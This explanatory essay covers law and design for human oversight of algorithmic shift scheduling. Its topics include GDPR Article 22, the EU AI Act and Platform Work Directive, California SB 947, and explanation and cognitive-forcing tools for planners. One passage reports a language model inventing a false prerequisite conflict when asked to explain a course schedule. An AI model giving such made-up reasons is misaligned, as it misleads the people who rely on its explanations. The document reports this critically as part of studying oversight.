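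Answering individual questions could take more time, because the questions keep coming. If each of the 22 nurses queries two entries a month and each conversation takes ten minutes, the manager spends more than seven hours a month on them. Managers at the Taiwanese hospital spent six hours on the entire schedule. An employer that wants to keep most of the time its software saves could have the program attach a short, specific reason to every refusal, so that managers need to talk only to those who still disagree. The employer should also set aside time for those conversations, because a manager who has none will tell people that the system did it.

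Delay is a more serious objection when the planner has to fill a gap at half past five in the morning, because nobody can hold a meeting then. But staff can agree the rules beforehand, for example that the planner asks volunteers first and calls nobody in twice in one week. An employer in a hurry to introduce a new tool could start with provisional weights and schedule an employee review after three months. Before signing the contract, it should check that it can change the weights, because some suppliers may not allow it.

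## How much human involvement the law requires

The law sometimes requires employers to give staff reasons for scheduling decisions and to review those decisions. These duties often depend on whether a person or a program made the decision. Lawmakers and judges have distinguished the two in different ways, so the same rota can count as a human decision under one law and an automated one under another.

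Suppose Nadia works part-time in a clothes shop. The chain's program gives each employee a reliability score and offers fewer hours to those who score badly. Nadia missed three shifts in March because she was ill. Her score fell, and the program cut her hours from 24 a week to 12. The store manager approved the rota for 30 people in two minutes and never saw the score. Nadia's options, if she has any, depend on which law applies and how much the manager's approval counts under it.

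### Decisions based "solely" on software

The best-known test is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An employer can automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

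Many allocation decisions have too small an effect to qualify. In 2018, Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidance that gives the example of decisions that deny someone a job opportunity or put them at a serious disadvantage. Halving Nadia's hours would probably qualify, but moving her from Tuesday to Wednesday wouldn't. Giving her the worst shifts for a year falls somewhere in between.

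Under the 2018 guidance, one click from the store manager doesn't take the chain outside Article 22, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. An employer can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Dutch regulator's guidance also treats a rubber stamp as no human intervention.

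The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same approach in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The court found too little evidence of what the team knew and did, and concluded that its role had been little more than symbolic. It therefore treated the closures as automated decisions, so Uber owed the drivers an explanation.

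In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in a separate case. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed, and told Reuters, in a story that Euronext carried, that it had never automated permanent deactivation.

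Both Uber cases were about people losing access to work altogether, which is more serious than a bad rota, but they still help in judging what Nadia's manager did. The manager had the authority to change the rota, but spent only two minutes on 30 people, or four seconds each, and didn't know that the score existed. A court that followed the Amsterdam ruling would probably find that nobody had reviewed Nadia's hours.

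An acceptance rate doesn't show whether a manager considered the proposals, so an employer that wants to rely on human review needs evidence of what its managers looked at and how long they had.

### When a score is itself the decision

Some employers have a better argument than the chain, because their managers do look at each case before following the software's score. The EU's Court of Justice decided in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21) that this may not be enough human involvement.

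SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms. It also argued that it supplied information and the lenders made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender didn't know how the score worked. SCHUFA, which did know, would have owed no explanation because it hadn't decided anything.

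Nadia's position is similar. Her manager can't explain the reliability score, and the people who designed it had no part in making her rota. After SCHUFA, she can argue that the score determined her hours even if the manager had spent ten minutes on them. The judgment also undermines the idea that a tool automatically falls outside Article 22 if it only assists.

The SCHUFA ruling leaves some questions about scheduling open. The court set no figure for how strongly someone must rely on a score. SCHUFA was also a separate company that chose its own scoring method, whereas a scheduling supplier usually processes staff data on the employer's instructions. When it does, the employer keeps the GDPR's main duties and can't claim that the supplier made the decision.

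The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act writes into law roughly the same test that European regulators had set out in guidance.

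The same Act made automated decisions easier to use. An employer no longer needs a contract, a law or consent to justify one, unless it involves sensitive data such as health records. The employer must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Whether Nadia's missed shifts count as health data may depend on whether the program records that she was ill or only that she was absent.

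The EU may loosen its own version. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed restructuring Article 22, as Rijo also reports. Under the proposal, an employer could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### Software that supports a decision

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 largely avoids the dispute over whether human approval is just a formality. It defines automated decision-making systems as those that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect people who do platform work, including decisions on their assignments, earnings and working time. The directive therefore covers a delivery company just as fully when a dispatcher approves every rota as when no one does.

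The directive also requires the platform to tell workers which kinds of decision its systems take or support, what the main parameters are and how much each one counts. For a scheduling system, this would include some information about the penalty weights. The platform must have enough staff to oversee the systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them, and it may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing so. At least every two years, it must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, with the participation of workers' representatives.

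A human must make any decision to suspend or remove a worker, and any other decision that is equally damaging. For other decisions, workers can get an explanation and speak to a contact person with the authority to discuss the case. They can also request a review of the most important of these decisions, and the platform must answer within two weeks. Two weeks is quick for a disputed account closure but often too slow for a disputed Saturday shift, because the worker will already have worked it or lost the pay.

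EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by EUobserver. About ten others had finished consulting or published work plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted only three the day before, leaving out Lithuania. Germany had published no draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

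The delay matters because a directive normally binds private companies only through national law. A courier in Berlin can't yet sue a platform for breaking the directive's oversight rules, although the GDPR still protects her.

The directive doesn't cover Nadia in any country, because she works for a shop rather than a platform. It might cover a nurse who picks up shifts through an agency's app, but it doesn't cover a colleague on the same ward who gets her rota from the ward manager. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that even together, the directive, the GDPR and the AI Act don't cover some algorithmic management tools in conventional jobs. They add that a system can comply with data protection rules and still produce unfair schedules.

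In December 2025 the European Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the Commission to fill the gap by proposing a law on algorithmic management in all workplaces (European Parliament, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025). The Commission plans to include the subject in its Quality Jobs Act. Its second consultation with unions and employers ran until 28 September 2026, and the proposal was due before the end of the year (European Commission, 2026). On 30 November Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the proposal would be adopted in early December. No report of its adoption had appeared by 5 December.

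When the Commission adopts the Quality Jobs Act, it will still be a proposal that Parliament and the member states have to negotiate. According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the Commission hadn't decided whether it would be one directive or several separate laws. If it is a directive, national governments will need more time to implement it, so employees like Nadia are unlikely to benefit for several years.

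### Which scheduling tools are high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their intended use, with the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Point 4 of Annex III lists the high-risk uses in employment. Besides recruitment, these cover AI intended to make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal; to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour; or to allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics".

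Whether a scheduling tool is on the list therefore depends on what information it uses. A program that forecasts customers by the hour and recommends six people for Saturday afternoon doesn't allocate tasks to specific people. A program that gives Nadia fewer hours because of her attendance record allocates work based on individual behaviour. The Taiwanese hospital's system, which estimates how much work each nurse can take on, would probably also be high-risk if a European hospital used it.

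Tools that match people to shifts by qualification and availability are harder to classify. A nursing qualification is arguably a personal characteristic, but a rule that only intensive-care nurses work in intensive care seems far from what lawmakers were worried about. The Act also applies only to AI systems, which it defines as those that infer their outputs from the data they receive, and excludes systems that only carry out rules people have written. A supplier whose program adds up penalties may argue that it sells an optimiser and not AI, but that argument will be weaker if a learned model helps set the penalties.

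Article 6(3) exempts some tools on the list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a tool has to meet at least one of four conditions. The scheduling examples in the table are illustrations and don't come from the Act.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Possible example in scheduling |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting emailed holiday requests by date |
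| It improves the result of work a person has already finished | Tidying the notes a planner wrote for the night staff |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews them | Flagging that a finished rota gives juniors more nights than usual |
| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Collecting certificates before a planner checks who is qualified |

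A ranked list of people to call when someone is ill does more than prepare for a decision, because a planner in a hurry will probably ring the first name. A supplier might still try to fit almost any decision-support tool into the last row, since every recommendation prepares for a decision.

Under the Act, a tool on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Nadia's score is a clear example. A program that predicts which nurses will be ill next week also profiles them, but one that predicts only how many will be ill does not. The most useful scheduling tools tend to use data about individuals, so many will lose the exemption.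 Suppliers who think their tool is exempt must document why.

For a high-risk system, the Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the supplier and the employer. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a recommendation, and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though the experiments described earlier suggest that awareness alone may not help much. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the system and tell workers and their representatives before using it.

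Neither article specifies how long a reviewer must have for each decision. A court might one day decide that "support" includes time. Until then, an employer could train its store managers, give them full authority to change the rota and still leave them four seconds per person.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 and in force three days later, postponed these duties from their original date of 2 August 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). The new date for the uses in Annex III, including employment, is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A chain that buys its scheduling program in 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties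 for some years, although a supplier that keeps updating its product may lose the exemption sooner.

### Sole and primary reliance in California

California's SB 947 distinguishes two degrees of dependence on software. It became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. It succeeds SB 7, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026).

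The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines an automated decision system as one that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "assist or replace" human judgement. An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must drop the software's output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee gets a written notice, the name of someone to contact and a right to a description of the data used.

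The text doesn't define "primarily", but once someone shows that the employer used software for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. An employer that keeps no record of what its managers considered will find that difficult.

The required check can miss errors because the law lets the reviewer corroborate a score with the same data that produced it. If a faulty clock recorded Nadia as absent, a manager who looks at the clock's records will find that they agree with her score. Personnel files and interviews also count as corroboration and would be more likely to reveal the mistake, but the law doesn't require the reviewer to use them.

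The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If corroborating a decision takes two hours of a manager's time at $40 an hour, an employer that cares only about cost will do it if the chance of a penalty is above 16 per cent. Courts can also award remedies such as punitive damages and legal fees, so the real deterrent may be stronger.

SB 947's rules on human review don't cover shift allocation, so the chain can let a program write every rota in California without anyone corroborating it. Nadia might argue that cutting her hours for missed shifts was discipline, a term the law doesn't define. She may have a better argument under a different part of the law, which bans using software in any way that violates employment law or penalises workers for exercising their rights. If California's sick-leave law protected her absences, that ban could apply to the rota.

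The regulations of California's privacy agency, which SB 947 leaves in place, come closer to scheduling because they treat the allocation of work as a significant decision. From January 2027, they impose duties on larger businesses that use technology to wholly or substantially replace a human decision. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. This standard is close to the European idea of meaningful involvement. California's anti-discrimination rules for automated systems in employment have also applied since 1 October 2025 (CDF Labor Law (2026)).

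### Rules that apply whoever decided

Some laws apply regardless of how much a person contributed. The most relevant case about shifts is a discrimination ruling involving Deliveroo, the food delivery company, issued by a court in Bologna on 31 December 2020.

Deliveroo's riders booked their shifts for the following week on Mondays. Those with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., the next group from 3 p.m., and everyone else from 5 p.m., by which time many of the good slots were gone. One statistic measured reliability, which fell if a rider missed a booked shift or cancelled late. Another measured how often the rider worked at peak times on weekends.

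Unions sued Deliveroo because its system rated riders who missed a shift to go on strike as less reliable, just like those who overslept. The court found this discriminatory because it put riders with a protected reason for their absence at a disadvantage. It also found that Deliveroo could have taken reasons into account, because it already did so in a few situations, such as technical faults in the app. Treating all other absences alike was therefore the company's choice. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000 in damages, though the company had stopped using the system by then.

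Deliveroo's riders picked their own shifts, and the program's ranking only decided who could pick first. The company was still responsible for the result. Having a manager approve each Monday's ranking would have made no difference, because the fault was in the ranking rule, which counted illness as unreliability. Nadia's case is much the same, since her program does this too. If her absences were due to a disability, she could bring a discrimination claim in many countries without proving that a machine made the decision.

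New South Wales, in Australia, took a similar approach in 2026, when it amended its workplace safety legislation to cover "digital work systems", which include algorithms, AI, automation, online platforms and ordinary software. A business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that allocating work through such a system doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. It must consider whether the system leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures or surveillance, or discriminatory decisions. Union officials who suspect a breach can, under certain conditions, require the business to help them inspect the system.

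This law avoids two problems found in the others. It applies whether or not the software is AI, so a supplier gains nothing by calling its product an optimiser. It also applies to a harmful rota however senior the person who approved it. Its weakness is that safety law doesn't entitle an employee to a reason for a particular refusal, such as when a safe rota makes Ana miss her brother's wedding.

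The table applies these laws to Nadia, supposing in each case that she works where the law is in force.

| Law | What brings a decision under it | Does it cover Nadia's cut in hours? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision without real human involvement | Probably, since nobody considered her case |
| UK Act of 2025 | The same, with "meaningful human involvement" in the statute | Probably, though its safeguards mostly come after the decision |
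| Platform Work Directive | Software that takes or supports significant decisions on a platform | No, because she works for a shop |
| AI Act | AI that allocates tasks by behaviour or traits | Yes, from December 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal that relies on software | Only if the cut counts as discipline, or breaks another law |
| New South Wales | Software that allocates work in a way that endangers workers | Only if the new hours put her health or safety at risk |

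### Who is liable

Nearly all of these laws make the employer liable. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data pays the fines and compensates people for harm, and in scheduling that is normally the employer. Discrimination law usually treats a manager's acts at work as the employer's own. Nadia can bring a claim without first finding out whether the store manager, head office or the supplier caused the cut.

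Planners can be personally liable, though they rarely are. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employee who discriminates in the course of their work can be liable along with the employer. The Act protects employees who reasonably relied on their employer's statement that their actions were lawful. If head office had assured the store manager that the program complied with discrimination law, the manager would have a good defence, at least until someone pointed out that the program was penalising sick staff. Planners who notice such a pattern should report it in writing to protect themselves and their colleagues.

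An employer can also discipline a manager over a bad rota without going to court. Of the laws above, only the Platform Work Directive directly protects overseers from punishment for overriding a system, and it does not cover planners in shops or hospitals.

An American case has cast doubt on software suppliers' defence that they only sell a tool. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination, rather than the employers who used its software, saying that more than 100 of them had rejected him after he applied through it. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed. She reasoned that Workday could be the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had given it their traditional job of screening and rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that the software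 had discriminated.

Assigning shifts is traditionally part of an employer's job, as hiring is, so an employee could try the same argument against the supplier of a scheduling program. The argument would be strongest where managers approve whatever the program proposes. A supplier could reply that its customers' managers make the real choices, so it has a commercial reason to describe its product as an assistant. That label reassures employees about human control, but suppliers may also use it to leave the legal risk with their customers.

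Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers are responsible for the design of a high-risk system, and employers for how they use it. But an employer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the supplier's duties. For example, a head office that buys a sales forecasting tool and adapts it to rank employees for shifts would take on those duties.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective program can claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness. A nurse who crashes her car after a program ignored the legal rest period might have a claim if she can show that the defect caused the accident. Nadia couldn't use the directive because she lost wages but wasn't injured. For most bad rotas, staff will still realistically be able to sue only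 their employer, which can then try to recover the money from the supplier under their contract.

### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks many of these laws expect oversight that people can't reliably provide, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. His 2022 article on government algorithms, mentioned earlier for its evidence about overrides, surveyed 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, require human discretion or require meaningful human involvement. He argues that by assuming this oversight works, the policies also legitimise flawed tools, since officials may adopt a program they wouldn't trust alone if a person is there to catch its mistakes. That person then gets the blame if the program causes harm.

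The chain that employs Nadia illustrates the second objection. It would probably be embarrassed to announce that a program halves people's pay for being ill. An "approve" button lets it say instead that store managers make all staffing decisions, and it may persuade itself that this is a safeguard.

Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify giving it any role in the decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Private employers don't answer to a public in this way, but a works council could play a similar role.

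One reply to Green's objection is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which the law can change. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that overseers are effective if they have enough power over the system, enough access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct and the right intentions. The Amsterdam judges looked for something like the first two, and the AI Act requires authority and training. This answers part of the objection, but the economic results described earlier suggest that good software makes even capable people stop checking, and no law discussed here deals with that.

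Another reply is that rotas differ from the decisions Green had in mind, such as whether to hold a defendant before trial. A ward manager knows the people involved, can talk to them and often has weeks to change the plan. Managers' judgement did help in the Peruvian experiment on assigning cases. The reply is weaker for a warehouse manager who gets a new recommendation every few minutes.

The most persuasive reply is that reviewing entries after a complaint is much easier than checking them all. In the earlier example, a check takes three minutes and 1 per cent of entries are wrong, so a planner who checks every entry spends five hours for each error found. If the planner checks only the entries that employees complain about, and one complaint in three is justified, each error takes nine minutes to find. The reviewer also doesn't need to be better than the software at making rotas. Nadia's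 manager, for example, would only need to confirm that she was ill in March and have the authority to restore her hours.

That argument supports rights to an explanation and a review more than it supports a duty to have someone approve each decision. It also suggests that Green's objection applies most to the GDPR and the UK Act. Under those laws, an employer's duties shrink once a person is involved, so the employer benefits from adding a reviewer who does just enough to satisfy a court. Under the Platform Work Directive, the duties stay the same whether or not a person approves the decision, so a token reviewer gives the platform no legal advantage. A law for ordinary workplaces that used the words "take or support" would also remove the incentive for Nadia's employer to add a token reviewer.

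## Giving the planner the means to decide

Nadia's manager had the authority to restore her hours, but spent four seconds on them and didn't know that a score had cut them. A planner needs both control and knowledge to be responsible for a schedule, and an employer can turn these conditions into practical requirements. The planner should be able to change an entry without much effort or fear of punishment, and to find out why the software chose it and what else was possible. Good software can provide some of this, but the rest depends on the planner's job, including whether it leaves enough time to use the software.

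### Proposals a planner can judge

A planner can judge one change more easily than a month of shifts, so a tool can propose changes to an existing plan, as the nurse-scheduling prototype does. A participant in its trial told Rollwagen and colleagues that it was better to build a basic structure and then adjust it with the AI than to receive a finished plan. Someone still has to build that structure, though, and another participant thought that making a plan by hand takes a day to a day and a half.

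A tool that proposes changes one at a time can also miss improvements that require two changes together. Suppose Nina wants Saturday night off and Omar is happy to work it. Taking Nina off grants her wish, which removes 1 penalty point, but leaves the shift a nurse short, which adds 10. Adding Omar first overstaffs the shift. If the tool proposes only single changes that lower the total penalty, it will suggest neither, even though making both would lower it. The tool should therefore be able to propose a swap as one item.

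A tool can also show two or three schedules side by side, with the effects of each on staff and patients. In the earlier example, Schedules A and C had the same score, and a planner who saw both would probably have chosen C because it spread the refusals. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises existing tools for explaining only the machine's choice, which gives people no help with other options. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes an alternative, "evaluative AI", as providing evidence for or against an option the person is considering, without necessarily recommending one. With such a tool, the planner could move Omar to Saturday night on the screen and see which wishes, rest periods and staffing levels would be affected.

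Comparing schedules takes longer than approving one, and whoever decides which schedules to show still limits the planner's choice. The three best-scoring schedules may differ only in who works one Tuesday, so it would be more useful to show schedules that differ in who gets the unpopular shifts.

Planners can protect their own judgement by making a draft before they see the software's. This takes longer, since people are faster and feel more confident when they see the AI's recommendation first, according to *From Evidence to Decision*. An employer could therefore ask for a draft of only the hardest part of the schedule, such as the two weeks around Christmas. But a planner whose draft agrees with the software's may stop checking, even if both rely on the same out-of-date skills record. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists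 trusted AI recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when these matched their own judgement.

Showing planners the weights has almost no downside and lets them explain a result like Schedule A. Letting them change the weights is riskier. A manager who wants a friend to have Saturday off could adjust the weights until the program recommends it, and the favour would look like the software's choice. Planners should be able to try other weights on a copy of the schedule, but only named people should be able to change the real weights, and only between planning periods and after consulting staff. Before making a change, those people can rerun the last few months' schedules with the new weights to see who would have gained and lost.

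### Why Nina and not Omar?

People who question a schedule often have an alternative in mind. For *Modeling and generating user-centered contrastive explanations* (2024), Lerouge, Gicquel and colleagues worked with DecisionBrain, a French company whose software assigns jobs and routes to mobile workers. Its clients ask, for example, why an employee called Ellen isn't doing task 27 straight after task 17, when her route passes close to it. A contrastive explanation tells them why the software chose what it did rather than what they expected. A counterfactual explanation, like the one that would help Ana, describes what would have to change for the software to choose differently.

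*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for generating contrastive explanations. Suppose the current rota has 14 penalty points and a planner asks why Nina is working on Saturday night and not Omar. The program turns the question into two requirements, that Omar works that night and that Nina doesn't. It adds a third, that the penalty total must not exceed 14, and looks for a rota that meets all three and every rule of the ward. There are three possible results.

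| What the program finds | What this means | What the planner might tell Nina |
|---|---|---|
| A rota that meets every requirement | The alternative is equally good | "I can give the shift to Omar" |
| The request conflicts with the ward's rules | The alternative is impossible | "Omar doesn't have the certificate that this shift needs" |
| The request conflicts with the rules only if the total must stay within 14 points | The alternative is possible but worse | "Omar would lose a day off that he asked for" |

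If there is a conflict, the program looks for a minimal set of requirements that can't all hold at once. Removing any one of them resolves the conflict, so the explanation leaves out rules that have nothing to do with Nina's shift. The method doesn't calculate how much worse an alternative is, which a planner would want to know, since 1 extra point may be acceptable when 40 are not. The planner can find this out by rerunning the scheduling program, as in Ana's case.

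Lera-Leri and colleagues tested their method on university course plans and project schedules, using a language model to turn each set of conflicting rules into ordinary text. When the model received the rules as a plain list, its text included 64 per cent of the reasons for course plans and 69 per cent for projects. When it also received a map of how the rules were connected, its text included 84 and 85 per cent, but still left out about one reason in six.

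A language model without access to the calculation can invent a reason. In one example, the researchers asked why a course wasn't in the third semester, when moving it there would have been just as good. The model wrongly replied that the move would violate the prerequisites of other courses. A ward manager could repeat such an answer to a nurse who has no way to check it. The scheduling program should therefore work out the reasons and leave only the wording to the language model.

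The calculation took less than a minute for more than three-quarters of the project questions. The main effort comes earlier, when an expert has to specify how each type of question and rule translates into mathematics and back into words. Explanations help most when people can check them easily. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A planner can confirm in seconds that Omar lacks a certificate, but a claim of "better overall balance" is nearly impossible to check.

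*Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues, 2022) reports a study at the bank J.P. Morgan that compared a program's explanations with ones people wrote. Ten people who had made schedules with the bank's tool explained why a fictional employee couldn't have an office desk on the day she wanted. They took just over three minutes per explanation, and none gave a valid reason for every desk that had gone to someone else. The program did so in less than a second. Another 28 employees each picked the three most satisfying of six explanations in each of two scenarios, choosing the program's explanations 106 times and the human ones 62 times.

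However, the most popular human explanation was also the vaguest. In one scenario, it was only that too many people had asked for Thursday. An employer therefore can't judge an explanation by how satisfied employees are with it. A single refusal may also have hundreds of valid explanations, so a manager can leave out a colleague's confidential meeting, but can also choose the reason least likely to provoke a complaint. The employer should record the most important reason, even if the employee receives a different one to protect someone's privacy.

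Contrastive explanations, which describe how the AI's choice differs from the one a person would probably make, may also help planners keep their skills. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested them in an experiment with 628 people, reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. The contrastive explanations improved independent decision-making more than explanations that justified only the AI's choice, with no loss of accuracy. A scheduling tool could predict that the manager would pick Omar and explain why it picked Nina instead.

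### When no valid schedule exists

Sometimes no schedule satisfies every rule, and the planner needs to know why. Strahl, Hall and colleagues (2024) describe a prototype from the aircraft maker Airbus that explains such dead ends. It assigns about 20 teams of workers to tasks whose times are already fixed. There may be a few dozen tasks or up to a thousand, over a period of six to 24 hours. Each task needs one team with the right skills, and no team can do two tasks at once. A planner uses the prototype as follows:

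1. The planner loads the tasks and teams, and the program looks for a valid allocation that uses as few teams as possible. It displays the result as a chart with one row per team.
2. The planner reviews the chart and can override any allocation.
3. If no valid allocation exists, the program finds a minimal set of conflicting constraints and describes each in words. It also draws a chart with as many tasks allocated as possible and puts the rest in a top row labelled "Unset".
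4. The planner chooses how to make a valid allocation possible.

The prototype offers three methods for the last step. In the first, the planner resolves conflicts one at a time, choosing a constraint to relax for each, until none remain. In the second, the program proposes a minimal set of relaxations that would resolve every conflict at once. If the planner accepts only some of them, the program calculates a new set. The third method makes tasks optional and gives each a priority, which the planner can change to influence which tasks the program leaves out.

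Suppose a ward needs two nurses with intensive-care certificates on Saturday night, and only Nina, Omar and Lena have one. Nina is on leave, and Omar has already worked the maximum of five days in a row. The requirement for two nurses, Nina's leave and Omar's limit can't all hold. The planner can ask Nina to come back, let Omar work a sixth day, or run the shift with one certified nurse. Each option puts the burden on someone different, so the planner has a real decision to make and knows the alternatives.

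If a program can show why no schedule works, designers have less need to make legal rules soft constraints. The rules can stay hard until an authorised person relaxes one. The employer has to decide who can relax each rule, though no one should be able to approve a breach of the law. For example, a ward manager might be allowed to refuse a wish but have to ask a senior nurse before running a shift with too few certified staff.

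In tests on 20 realistic cases for each length of schedule, the prototype took about a second to find an explanation. The explanations contained ten constraints on average, which is a lot for a planner to read at half past five in the morning. Strahl and colleagues had not yet tested the prototype with users, so there is no evidence that it improves planners' decisions. They also note that planners may keep some constraints in their heads. The program can't take these into account, so it may accept a schedule that an experienced planner would reject.

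### Making planners think first

A tool can also use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see or accept its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this online with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three forcing versions, people had to click to see the suggestion, choose for themselves first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient to replace.

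| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than those with no AI. Forcing also hardly changed the overall result. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that right answers on the other three-quarters fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. Forcing seems to have made people reject some good advice as well as bad. That is worthwhile when accepting a bad suggestion does more harm than rejecting a good one, as when a change would leave a night shift without a certified nurse, but not for a routine swap.

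Participants found the forcing versions more complex. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on the full task, which included choosing the replacement. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

Later tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people who don't enjoy effortful thinking learned more when shown an explanation without a recommendation, but they also over-relied on the AI more. Getting people to think therefore doesn't always make them more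 independent. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance and trust.

Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait before each of 40 proposals would take 20 minutes of a planner's time. An employer should probably reserve forcing for the few changes that could do serious harm.

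### Time, authority and training

Planners need time to review the schedule without other duties. A ward manager who is also looking after patients doesn't really have an hour for this, even if the job description includes one. The employer can put that hour on the rota and pay someone else to look after the patients.

Authority to refuse means that the planner's change takes effect immediately and a superior has to act to reverse it. If the planner must ask permission first, the software's recommendation stands whenever the superior is too busy to respond. An employer can still cap overrides of headcounts if it has tested the cap.

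The employer should also judge an override by what the planner knew at the time. Suppose a manager keeps an extra nurse on duty because the forecast gives a 40 per cent chance of heavy snow, and it doesn't snow. The nurse isn't needed, but the decision may have been sensible. However, if reasoned overrides are protected, a manager can invent a good reason for helping a friend, so someone also needs to look for patterns across many overrides.

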